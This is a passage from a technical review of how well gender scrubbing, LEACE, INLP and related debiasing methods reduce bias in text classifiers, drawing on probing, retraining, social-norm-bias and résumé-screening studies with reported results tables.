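The collapse comes from the imbalance in the training data, where about 90% of the women were nurses, compared with 13% of the men. Suppose fine-tuning gives all nurses the same vector, $n$, and all surgeons the same vector, $s$. The average vector is then $0.90n + 0.10s$ for women and $0.13n + 0.87s$ for men. LEACE makes these averages equal, which requires $n = s$, so nurses and surgeons become indistinguishable. Real representations vary within each occupation, but fine-tuning pushes them toward this simplified case. LEACE's effect on the gap also varied widely between training runs, so the 10.2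 is very uncertain.

Kuzmin and colleagues avoided most of the damage by using the LEACE-edited predictions only for the texts whose predicted probabilities changed most, at most 15% of the total. This left most correct predictions unchanged and brought the gap close to that of adversarial training, which requires retraining the model.

None of the fairness experiments on INLP, LEACE, density matching, Obliviator or the autoencoder measured sufficiency or precision by group. Complete erasure rules out sufficiency when base rates differ. In the invented pool with 50 male and 20 female surgeons, a classifier that flags 35 people of each gender can be right about all 35 men but no more than 20 of the women, so its precision for women is at most 57%.

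## Probing and retraining tests of scrubbed models

If a probe predicts a protected attribute better than chance, scrubbing left some information about that attribute. This does not show that the task classifier uses the information or performs worse for any group because of it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone, because a different probe might succeed.

### Predicting gender from scrubbed biographies

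De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text itself. Because occupation is a clue to gender, they used equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. Of the 28 occupations, 21 had at least 1,000 training biographies for each gender, and they took 1,000 per gender from each, for a total of 42,000. On test biographies balanced in the same way, where guessing would be right half the time, a logistic regression on word counts predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent network with 68.2%.

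Biographies of men and women in the same occupation differ in more than names, pronouns and titles. The recurrent network gave the most weight to *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. A longer deletion list would remove these, but so many other words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it infeasible to delete them all.

The occupation classifier trained on scrubbed biographies gave the word *women* more weight than the one trained on biographies with pronouns. It gave *women* some weight even in occupations with little or no TPR gap, so a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap.

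How much gender information remains after scrubbing depends on what else a text mentions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether 18 language models could infer gender and ethnicity from anonymised résumés with added details such as languages and leisure activities. The F1 scores for gender were between 0.91 and 0.98 with these details and 0.47 without them. The models inferred gender from leisure and extracurricular activities and ethnicity from languages. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), gender was still easy to predict from German résumés written by language models, even after they were anonymised and their gendered wording was replaced. The clues included neutral words such as *Sport*. Ethnicity was much harder to predict.

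### From accuracy to description length

A probe's accuracy can be misleading because a large probe can memorise its training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) shows this with word vectors from ELMo, an encoder older than BERT. Voita and Titov trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict labels they had assigned to words at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the parts of speech and 96.3% for the random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them.

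Their alternative measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit when the probe rates two labels equally likely, nearly 0 when $p$ is close to 1, and large when $p$ is close to 0.

The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks:

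1. Send the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use that probe to encode the next block, then return to step 2 until no labels remain.

If the first block holds $m$ of the $n$ labels, and $q_j$ is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct value of label $j$, the total cost is

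$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe, $n \log_2 K$, divided by $L$. Higher compression means the attribute is easier to extract. In an invented example, two encoders represent the same 1,000 people, half of them women. The table shows the probability that a probe assigns to the correct gender in each block.

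| Labels | Encoder 1 | Bits | Encoder 2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 74 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–500 | 0.8 | 97 | 0.6 | 221 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.9 | 76 | 0.9 | 76 |
| Total | | 346 | | 497 |
| Compression | | 2.9 | | 2.0 |

Both probes end up performing equally well, but the first needs fewer examples, so gender is easier to extract from encoder 1. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the part-of-speech labels took 173 kilobits to encode and the random labels took 302. They also varied the probe's size and depth. On the lowest layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking of the two tasks in eight of ten settings, while description length gave the right one in all ten.

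Variational coding, an alternative to online coding, explicitly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agreed, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which online coding gave much tighter estimates.

### Compression after scrubbing and rebalancing

Orgad and colleagues used online coding with a linear probe to measure how easily gender could be extracted from their RoBERTa models. They probed the test biographies, which they had balanced by gender within each occupation so that the probe could not infer gender from occupation.

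| Encoder | Compression of gender |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, not fine-tuned | 10.12 |
| Random weights | 5.61 |
| Fine-tuned on original biographies | 4.12 |
| Fine-tuned on oversampled biographies | 8.52 |
| Fine-tuned on subsampled biographies | 3.57 |
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed biographies | 1.70 |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than halved the pretrained model's score. Scrubbing lowered it much further, while oversampling gave twice the score of ordinary fine-tuning. The small difference between subsampled and original biographies was not statistically significant.

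Gender was still far from hidden after scrubbing. A compression of 1.70 means that gender can be encoded in an average of 0.59 bits per person, so an ideal classifier could predict gender from the representation with at least about 70% accuracy.

The score of 5.61 for random weights shows why compression doesn't measure stereotypes. An untrained network has learned no associations between gender and occupation, but its output still contains information about the words in its input, including pronouns.

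### Retraining the classification layer

Subsampling reduced the fairness gaps most but left gender almost as extractable as ordinary fine-tuning did. Orgad and colleagues tested whether the bias could return by freezing each fine-tuned encoder, discarding its classification layer and training a new layer on the original biographies. They repeated this ten times for each encoder.

| Encoder's training data | Sufficiency, before | Sufficiency, after | TPR gaps (sum), before | TPR gaps (sum), after | TPR correlation, before | TPR correlation, after |
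|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.45 | 9.70 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.32 | 10.91 | 2.15 | 2.59 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 1.22 | 8.37 | 1.60 | 2.16 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 4.93 | 5.24 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The correlation is between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women. These figures come from the paper's full results; its summary table lists different sufficiency and separation scores for the retrained models, some of which contradict the paper's account of the experiment.

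Retraining the classification layer undid most of the benefit of subsampling but hardly affected the scrubbed model. Training on subsampled data doesn't teach the classification layer to use gender, but it also does little to remove gender information from the encoder's representation. When the new layer is trained on unbalanced data, where gender helps predict the label, it can use the information that remains.

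The scrubbed encoder gives a new layer much less information about gender. If the biographies used for retraining contained pronouns, as the original training data did, the encoder must have passed on little of the gender information in them. The retrained model still had the bias that scrubbing had never removed, including a TPR correlation of about 0.7.

Orgad and colleagues call the improvement from subsampling superficial. That is a fair warning to anyone who reuses the encoder, but the fairness gains are real as long as the original classification layer stays in place. A woman whom that layer correctly classifies as a surgeon benefits no matter how much gender information the encoder retains.

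The coreference experiments gave a similar result. The probe had to predict whether an occupation word was stereotypically male or female from its vector, with the pronouns masked. Compression was 1.98 after ordinary training, 2.07 after anonymisation and 1.50 after augmentation with gender-swapped copies. After retraining on the original data, the F1 difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 6.1 points for the ordinary model, 7.4 for the anonymised one and 3.7 for the augmented one. Anonymising names had therefore made the encoder slightly more biased, which became clear only after retraining.

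### Debiased encoders on new tasks

A more demanding test is to fine-tune the whole encoder again on different data. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing bias, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it on a second dataset without further bias mitigation.

For hate speech, the researchers penalised the model whenever removing an identity term such as *muslim* changed its prediction. This leaves the term in the text but discourages the model from relying on it. They then compared false positive rates for different groups on 77,000 sentences made from templates. The table gives the sum of the groups' differences from the overall rate, so lower is better. The datasets are posts from the websites Gab and Stormfront.

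| First dataset → second dataset | Second dataset only | Both, no bias reduction | Both, bias reduced on the first | Second only, bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other half of Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

When both datasets came from the same source, much of the benefit remained after the second round of fine-tuning. When they came from different websites, most of the improvement came from training on an additional hate speech dataset. Debiasing the first model reduced bias further, but only by an amount within the variation between runs. Reducing bias directly on the second dataset worked much better.

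The evidence for adversarial training is stronger on tweets in African American English. Jin and colleagues treated a large set of these tweets as harmless and measured accuracy as the share the model left unflagged. Accuracy was 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the second dataset, 79.0% after ordinary training on both, and 81.2% when the first round had used an adversary. Using an adversary only on the second dataset gave 77.5%.

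The benefit in occupation prediction did not carry over to coreference resolution. The F1 difference was smallest, at 8.0 points, without training on the biographies. It was 10.5 points after ordinary training on them and 9.3 after adversarial training, so the adversary may have limited the increase.

Freezing the encoder usually made bias worse instead of preserving the benefit. On the tweets, it lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to adapt, so the model relies on simple, misleading patterns.

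These results are more encouraging than Steed and colleagues' finding that debiasing a pretrained model hardly affected the fine-tuned one. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues reduced bias while training on a similar task, so the debiasing acted on the associations that the second task would use. They do not claim that the benefit will always transfer, and still recommend measuring bias after the final round of fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also reports that a debiasing method transfers between variants of a model, and presents this as evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning.

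### Bias that some measures miss

Tokpo and colleagues compared two common measures of gender associations in BERT-large. SEAT compares the vectors of stereotyped words, such as *nurse*, with those of gender words. LPBS compares the probabilities the model gives to male and female words in sentences such as "___ is a doctor". On both measures, a score closer to zero means less measured bias.

| Encoder | SEAT effect size | LPBS |
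|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 |
| Sent-debias | 1.68 | 0.51 |
| Counterfactual pretraining | 1.15 | 0.41 |

Context-debias looks very effective on SEAT and harmful on LPBS, while Sent-debias improves only LPBS. A developer who used a single measure could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about either method.

Tokpo and colleagues then trained a probe to distinguish the vectors of male words, such as *uncle*, from those of female words, such as *mother*. They applied it to stereotyped words to see whether it would classify *nurse* as female and *mechanic* as male. With the ordinary encoder, the probe's accuracy was 78%, and its predicted probabilities differed from 50% by an average of 20 percentage points. After Sent-debias, accuracy was still 76%, but the average difference was only 2 points.

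Sent-debias weakened the gender signal without removing it. A classification layer can compensate for a weak signal by giving it a larger weight, so the information remains usable.

Changes in the probe's accuracy didn't predict the TPR difference. Context-debias lowered the probe's accuracy to 62% without reducing the TPR difference on unscrubbed biographies. Sent-debias cut the average change in predicted probability after swapping gender words from 0.051 to 0.007, but hardly changed the TPR difference.

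### Equal treatment without hidden attributes

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of whether hiding an attribute reduces group gaps. The team, a different one from that behind *Fair Representation*, trained small networks on top of a frozen DeepMoji for tweet sentiment and a frozen BERT for biographies, using ordinary training and seven bias-reduction methods. They then trained a non-linear probe on each network's final representation.

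Two of the methods use contrastive learning to pull together representations with the same task label and mix those of different groups. One mixes groups across the whole dataset, and the other mixes them within each task label. FairBatch changes how often each group appears in training, and EOGLB changes the weight of each group's examples. Gate gives the network the person's group as an input and trains on balanced data. The table gives RMS gaps in percentage points and the probe's accuracy as a percentage.

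| Method | Tweets, RMS gap | Tweets, probe | Biographies, RMS gap | Biographies, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 14.4 | 86.7 | 11.4 | 97.6 |
| Diverse adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| Contrastive, whole dataset | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 15.9 | 80.1 | 14.8 | 84.9 |
| FairBatch | 9.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
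| EOGLB | 9.9 | 85.7 | 11.6 | 97.2 |
| Gate | 9.9 | 100 | 9.6 | 100 |

Gate has some of the smallest TPR gaps even though its representations reveal everyone's group by design, so a developer can reduce the gaps without hiding the attribute. Hiding much of the attribute also does not guarantee smaller gaps. On the biographies, the contrastive method that hides gender best has the largest gap.

Shen and colleagues calculated the correlation between how well a method hid the attribute and how equal its TPRs were. It was 0.07 on tweets and −0.22 on biographies. To calculate it, they grouped the methods into five families, fitted a distribution to each family's results and drew 20,000 random samples from it. The samples add no new evidence, so the correlations are much less certain than they would be with that many real observations. The comparison between individual methods is more convincing.

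These results are consistent with the theorem that completely removing gender within each occupation guarantees equal TPRs, because no method came close to removing gender from the biographies. The experiment tests partial removal, which is what scrubbing usually achieves.

Orgad and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Across their occupation models, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in summed TPR gaps before retraining but 45% afterwards. With DeBERTa, the figures were 0% and 20%. Extractability was thus more closely related to the bias that could return than to the bias already in the predictions. In coreference resolution, compression accounted for 82% of the variation even before retraining, so the relationship depends on the task.

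### Associations and performance

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) ask whether a model with stronger stereotypes also works less well for some groups of users. They examine associations between groups and words such as job titles, which is different from examining how easily someone's gender can be extracted.

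In one thought experiment, people come from the north, south, east and west. Southerners use the word *northern* when they complain, while northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier trained on their texts learns that *northern* is negative. Removing this association makes the classifier worse at recognising southerners' complaints and doesn't affect its accuracy for northerners. Reducing bias in how a model represents a group helps that group as users only if its members use the affected words more often than other people do, or in a different way.

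Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used LPBS and two relatives of SEAT to measure associations between gender and occupations. They measured performance by comparing how often each model's first guess for a missing word matched men's answers and women's answers. RoBERTa-base had one of the stronger gender associations on LPBS, but its performance differed by only 0.14 points between men and women. The larger uncased BERT had a weak association on LPBS and a difference of 0.91 points.

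They report only whether each correlation was positive or negative. The correlation between the sizes of their published LPBS scores and performance differences is about −0.04. With 13 models, the uncertainty runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the data rule out only a strong relationship. The performance differences also vary little, with a maximum of 1.63 points. The thought experiment is the better argument, but it shows only that the two measures can be independent.

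### When extractability matters

Extractability matters most when someone may train a new classifier on an existing encoder, as Orgad and colleagues' retraining test shows. Measuring it can also help when there are few labelled test examples, since the probe requires gender labels but not occupation labels. A low compression score is then a reason to expect less bias to return, but it can't replace measuring error rates by group.

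A probe's ability to recover a protected attribute also matters when the inference itself is the harm, as when a company stores or shares representations of private text. According to *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, probes predicted the gender of Stack Overflow users from their self-descriptions with 74.2% accuracy using BERT and 74.1% using Llama-3.1-8B. They predicted location with 51.0% accuracy using BERT and 60.6% using Llama.

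Removing information from the vectors may not be enough if the system also releases text. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studies clinical summaries written by language models. Even when a method reduced how much the vectors revealed about race, a simple classifier could still predict race from the summaries' wording better than chance. Most summaries did not mention race, so the classifier probably relied on details such as other illnesses, medications and social history.

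## Analyses of who is still misclassified

Group averages don't show which people a scrubbed classifier still misclassifies. The classifier may miss a female surgeon because she uses words it associates with women, or because her writing is less typical of surgeons.

### Proxy words after scrubbing

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for proxies in the attention weights of their recurrent network. The network computes a vector $h_t$ for each word in a biography, then combines them into a single representation:

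$$x = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The attention weights $\alpha_t$ sum to 1, and each sets how much a word's vector counts. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the words that their gender classifier weighted most heavily as candidate proxies for gender, then compared occupation classifiers trained with and without pronouns. Without pronouns, the weight on *women* rose in every occupation, and the weights on *wife* and *husband* rose less. They conclude that the classifier uses such words in place of the missing pronouns.

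Part of the rise could come from redistributing the pronouns' weight among the remaining words. Suppose the pronouns in a biography have a combined weight of 0.2 and *women* has 0.04. If the pronouns are removed and the other words keep their relative importance, the weight on *women* rises to 0.05. A comparison with neutral words would show how much of the rise this explains, but the researchers don't report one. Each $h_t$ also contains information from neighbouring words, and a high weight doesn't indicate which occupation the word favours. Low weights are no more reliable. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows, on the same biographies, that a model can rely on gender words while giving them almost no attention.

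The coefficients of a logistic regression are more direct evidence because they determine how adding a word changes the predicted probability. In *Social Norm Bias*, a follow-up that De-Arteaga co-wrote, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) examined the six occupations with the largest gender imbalances, using a classifier based on word counts from scrubbed biographies. The words that strongly affected both its occupation predictions and a separate model's gender predictions included *miss*, *mom*, *wife*, *mother* and *husband*. The deletion list contained *mrs* and *ms* but not *miss*.

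A word that reveals gender may also give information about the job. In a surgeon's biography, for example, *women* may refer to the patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why biographies still differ by gender after scrubbing: men and women may present themselves differently, or they may specialise in different parts of an occupation. They support the first with a study of LinkedIn profiles in which women were more modest about their accomplishments, but their own data can't distinguish between the two.

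The best remedy depends on why women are misclassified. If it is because they work in specialties that are rare in the training data, adding more biographies from those specialties should help, whereas deleting more words could make their occupations harder to recognise. Even so, a classifier that mislabels a surgeon because her specialty is unusual has still made an error.

### How unequal recognition compounds an imbalance

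The ratio of women to men among the people a classifier correctly identifies is their ratio in the occupation multiplied by $\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}/\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}$. A lower TPR for women than for men therefore reduces women's share in any occupation. The bag-of-words classifier had TPRs of 54.5% for female surgeons and 71% for male surgeons, so women made up 14.6% of surgeons but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. De-Arteaga and colleagues state their theorem only for the minority gender, because a lower TPR for that gender worsens the existing imbalance. If most members of an occupation are women, a lower TPR for women moves the identified group closer to balance, though a large enough gap would create an imbalance towards men.

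Scrubbing narrows the TPR gaps but doesn't close them, so imbalances in occupations still compound, though more slowly. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this compounding to a principle from political philosophy that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustices. The principle applies to an occupation if past discrimination helped cause its imbalance.

In the researchers' ten-round simulation, each pool contains only people the classifier correctly recognised in the previous round. Nobody joins from outside, and people wrongly labelled as surgeons are excluded. The researchers fitted a straight line relating the TPR gap to the share of women, then used it to estimate the gap in each round as that share changed. This assumes that differences between occupations indicate how the gap would change within one occupation over time. Different pairs of TPRs can have the same gap, such as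 60% and 80% or 70% and 90%, so the simulation gives a range of outcomes.

The simulation assumes that each round's pool consists of new people, with the same proportion of women as the group recognised in the previous round. If the same people returned with the same biographies, an unchanged classifier would recognise all of them again, and the share of women would stop falling after one round. Under these assumptions, if the surgeon TPRs stayed at 54.5% for women and 71% for men, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 1.2% in ten rounds. Real recruitment has new entrants and other ways to find candidates, so the simulation is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its speed.

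### Social norm bias

A classifier can also treat women in the same occupation unequally. It might mainly recognise the female surgeons whose biographies resemble those of male surgeons. Cheng and colleagues call this social norm bias and measure it as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression to predict from scrubbed text whether a biography originally used *she* or *he*, with men and women weighted equally within each occupation. Its predicted probability of *she* measures how feminine the biography reads.
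2. Among the women in each occupation, calculate the rank correlation between this femininity score and the occupation classifier's predicted probability for their true occupation.
3. Calculate the rank correlation, across occupations, between the result of step 2 and the share of women.

A positive final figure means the classifier tends to favour feminine biographies more in occupations with more women, and masculine ones more in occupations with more men. The femininity score is a rough measure, since the model behind it identifies the pronoun correctly only 68% of the time. But the weights that model gives to words have a correlation of 0.68 with American students' ratings of how feminine or masculine those words are, so the score does reflect ordinary ideas about gender.

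An invented example with four female surgeons shows why adjusting a threshold doesn't help. Suppose the classifier recognises 75% of male surgeons at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Femininity score | Probability of surgeon | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.2 | 0.90 | Recognised | Recognised |
| Second woman | 0.4 | 0.70 | Recognised | Recognised |
| Third woman | 0.6 | 0.45 | Missed | Recognised |
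| Fourth woman | 0.8 | 0.20 | Missed | Missed |

Lowering the women's threshold to 0.4 raises their TPR from 50% to 75% and closes the gap with men. The women's ranking by predicted probability stays the same, so the correlation between femininity and predicted probability is −1 at both thresholds. The classifier still misses the woman whose biography reads as most feminine. Adjusting thresholds this way for every occupation can bring the RMS gap to 0 without changing social norm bias.

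Cheng and colleagues compared threshold adjustment with several other methods, all on scrubbed biographies. Reweighting gives men and women equal total weight in each occupation. The separate-classifier method trains one classifier for each gender. The constrained method penalises unequal error rates during training, and the adversarial method uses a second model that predicts gender from the classifier's output. The RMS gaps are in percentage points. The last two columns give the final figure from step 3, first using a femininity score based on all words, then using one that excludes words relevant to the occupation.

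| Model and method | RMS gap | Correlation, all words | Correlation, irrelevant words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, reweighting | 6.1 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Word vectors, adjusted thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word vectors, separate classifiers | 6.0 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Word vectors, constrained | 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Word vectors, adversarial | 15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, reweighting | 11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
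| BERT, adjusted thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| BERT, separate classifiers | 22 | 0.48 | −0.05 |

Fine-tuned BERT was 84% or 85% accurate with all three methods. Adjusting thresholds doesn't change the order of people within a gender, so the correlations measured with that method also apply to a classifier that was only scrubbed. Fine-tuned BERT therefore had a social norm bias of 0.46 after scrubbing alone, and neither reweighting nor separate classifiers reduced it. Among the word-vector models, the adversarial method gave the lowest correlation but the largest RMS gap, so a developer who used only one of these measures could choose the wrong method.

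The last column shows a test of whether the bias comes from words that a classifier ought to use. *Computer*, for example, reads as slightly masculine, but it is good evidence that someone is a software engineer. Cheng and colleagues called a word relevant to an occupation if it was significantly more common in that occupation than in others, both among women and among men. About 40% of words were irrelevant to any given occupation. They then trained new femininity scorers on only those irrelevant words, and the scorers averaged 61% accuracy.

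For BERT, the correlation nearly disappears. The simplest interpretation is that fine-tuned BERT ranks some female surgeons low because their biographies contain less surgical vocabulary, which happens to read as masculine. Cheng and colleagues say that the trends are the same with irrelevant words as with all words, which is fair for some of the simpler models but not for BERT. The weaker scorers can't fully explain the difference, because they still gave a correlation of 0.60 for word vectors with adjusted thresholds.

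Even so, a correlation of −0.04 across only 28 occupations doesn't rule out social norm bias in fine-tuned encoders, because it is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.3. The test also excludes words that are part of an occupation's culture. If surgeons of both genders tend to write about leadership and awards, those words count as relevant, and a woman who leaves them out may still be at a disadvantage.

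The effect within an occupation can be small even when the correlation across occupations is high. Among female professors, for example, the correlation between femininity and predicted probability was about 0.1 with word counts and about −0.02 with word vectors.

### Gaps that close by levelling down

A TPR gap can close because the classifier recognises more women or because it recognises fewer men. Reducing one group's performance without helping the other is called levelling down. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one model has a TPR of 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off group, while a second has 65% and 95%. A metric based only on the ratio between the groups' TPRs favours the first model, even though both groups do better with the second.

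According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), levelling down happens because developers look for the most accurate model that is sufficiently equal, and most fairness metrics don't specify whose performance should change. It doesn't happen when model selection fails or when a model isn't expressive enough to treat the groups differently.

Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, looked for this in Bias in Bios with a logistic regression occupation classifier. They removed common words from the text, including every form of *he* and *she*. The table gives true positive rates (TPRs) for men and women after ordinary training, after a method that enforces equal TPRs, and after INLP, the repeated projection method.

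| | Ordinary: men, women | Equal TPRs enforced: men, women | INLP: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 78.7, 80.6 | 71.4, 73.4 | 76.8, 78.9 |
| Surgeons | 62.4, 36.1 | 40.2, 36.9 | 58.3, 42.6 |
| Nurses | 70.4, 80.5 | 69.9, 69.9 | 67.7, 75.5 |
| Teachers | 45.4, 59.0 | 34.5, 36.7 | 40.6, 51.5 |
| Comedians | 78.3, 62.3 | 74.1, 66.5 | 80.1, 70.6 |

Both methods reduced the RMS gap from 15.7 points to about 12, but they affected surgeons very differently. Enforcing equal TPRs narrowed the surgeon gap by 23 points, 22 of which came from a lower TPR for men. The TPR for women barely rose, so a hospital using the classifier to advertise a post would reach far fewer surgeons. INLP narrowed the gap by 10.6 points, 6.5 of which came from a higher TPR for women. That increase is uncertain because each gender's TPR varied by about 9 points between training runs, although the gap hardly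 varied.

Some losses for men may be unavoidable. If a classifier classifies a man correctly partly because his biography reads as male, removing that advantage lowers men's TPR. This can't explain the results for teachers, where both methods lowered the TPR for both genders. For comedians, INLP raised the TPR for both men and women.

Zhu and colleagues propose that debiasing should reduce the gap without lowering the TPR of the group whose TPR was initially lower. None of the four methods they tested met this standard in more than half of the occupations. They count even very small changes as successes, which is too lenient. Training separate classifiers did best, but it reduced the RMS gap only from 15.65 to 15.61 points. For the occupation "model", they counted a drop in the gap from 38.70 to 38.68 points as a success. Each group's TPR is more informative, and studies of fine-tuned encoders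 should report it alongside the gap.

### Combinations of attributes

Closing the gender gap can leave some men and women no better off, because people of the same gender also differ in race, age and income. Maheshwari and colleagues tested INLP and adversarial training on groups that combine several attributes, using a small network on top of a frozen BERT for the text tasks. The methods generally matched or improved on ordinary training for the worst-off group when there were one or two attributes, but most of the advantage disappeared with three or more. Each added attribute leaves fewer training examples per group for the methods to learn from.

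In one task, the model predicted anxiety from people's written answers, with groups defined by combinations of gender, race, age and income. The worst-off group had a false positive rate of 50% after ordinary training, 49% with INLP and 53% with adversarial training. These differences are within the variation between runs. Balanced accuracy was 62% or 63% in all three cases and did not show how poorly the model did for this group.

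Scrubbing for one attribute can hurt a smaller group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of the gender pay gap, part of which comes from a wage penalty for motherhood. A correction that considers only gender may disadvantage women without caring responsibilities or men who have them.

More recent tests of unscrubbed models also show that single-attribute results can be misleading. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) measures disparate impact, the ratio between groups' rates of favourable predictions, where 1 means equality. For a multilingual BERT predicting anxiety, the ratio was about 0.83 for single groups and below 0.72 for combinations of five attributes. Combining attributes makes groups smaller and estimates noisier, so some of the difference may be chance. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language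 Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) found that the answers of six large language models could still be uneven across combinations of race with gender or class even when the measured disparity was low.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares AI ratings of résumés whose names suggest one of six race-gender groups with ratings of nameless résumés, which are in effect scrubbed. The named résumés scored higher in some cases and lower in others, depending on the model and job. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a name from any of the six groups than with no name. Deleting the name would have raised that candidate's rating whichever group it suggested, but would not necessarily have changed the differences between groups.

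### Nonbinary people

The standard scrubbing list deletes *he* and *she* in all their forms but leaves *they*, *xe* and *hir*, so a scrubbed biography can still reveal that its subject is nonbinary. Representation scrubbing has a similar limit when its training labels contain only men and women, because it learns to remove what separates those two groups. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that fairness methods are unlikely to help groups absent from the data.

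Cheng and colleagues tried to fill this gap by searching for biographies with nonbinary pronouns. Since *they* usually refers to several people, the team checked a sample of 2,000 such biographies by hand. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies (21). Those that read as more feminine tended to get a higher predicted probability of "professor", with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36. With so few people, even a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.7.

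Other studies use artificial text. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tests how masked language models, the family that includes BERT, associate personality traits with pronouns such as *xe* and *ze*. Most of the models had little or no bias against these pronouns compared with male and female words. ALBERT was the exception, with small to medium biases. These associations were measured in pretrained models and may not predict errors after fine-tuning.

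*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on identical résumés with gender-neutral names followed by *she/her*, *he/him* or *they/them*. The models generally rated nonbinary candidates as the most qualified but did not consistently prefer them to men when deciding whom to hire. Two models recommended lower pay for nonbinary candidates than for men, and three recommended higher pay. Since high qualification ratings didn't guarantee favorable hiring or pay recommendations, a test of a scrubbed classifier would need to measure the decision the classifier will be used to make.

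## Tests on hiring, credit, clinical and forum text

Most of the evidence so far comes from biographies and tweets, where nobody's job or treatment depends on the prediction. A smaller group of studies, most from 2025 and 2026, tests scrubbing and related methods on résumés, credit records, medical transcripts and forum answers. Only one uses employers' decisions about real applicants.

### Deleting gender cues from real résumés

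Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm had called them back. They asked how much text they could delete before a screening model became worse at predicting callbacks.

The researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field of study and similar experience and skills, so that differences in occupation would not reveal gender. They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the 348,000 matched résumés. BigBird is an encoder like BERT that can process long documents.

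| Deleted from the résumés | Gender classifier | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as *waitress* | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| No further deletions | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 features that best predict gender | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the next 30,000 | BigBird | 0.54 |

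The screening model, also based on BigBird, predicted callbacks as well as before until deletions had lowered the AUROC for predicting gender to about 0.7. Further deletions made its callback predictions less accurate, and Parasurama and Sedoc describe the model as useless once gender was fully hidden.

The last two rows probably overstate how well deletion hides gender, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier after deleting the features it relied on. They also did not compare the model's predictions for men and women, so it is unknown whether the deletions made screening fairer.

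### Audits of anonymised résumés in 2026

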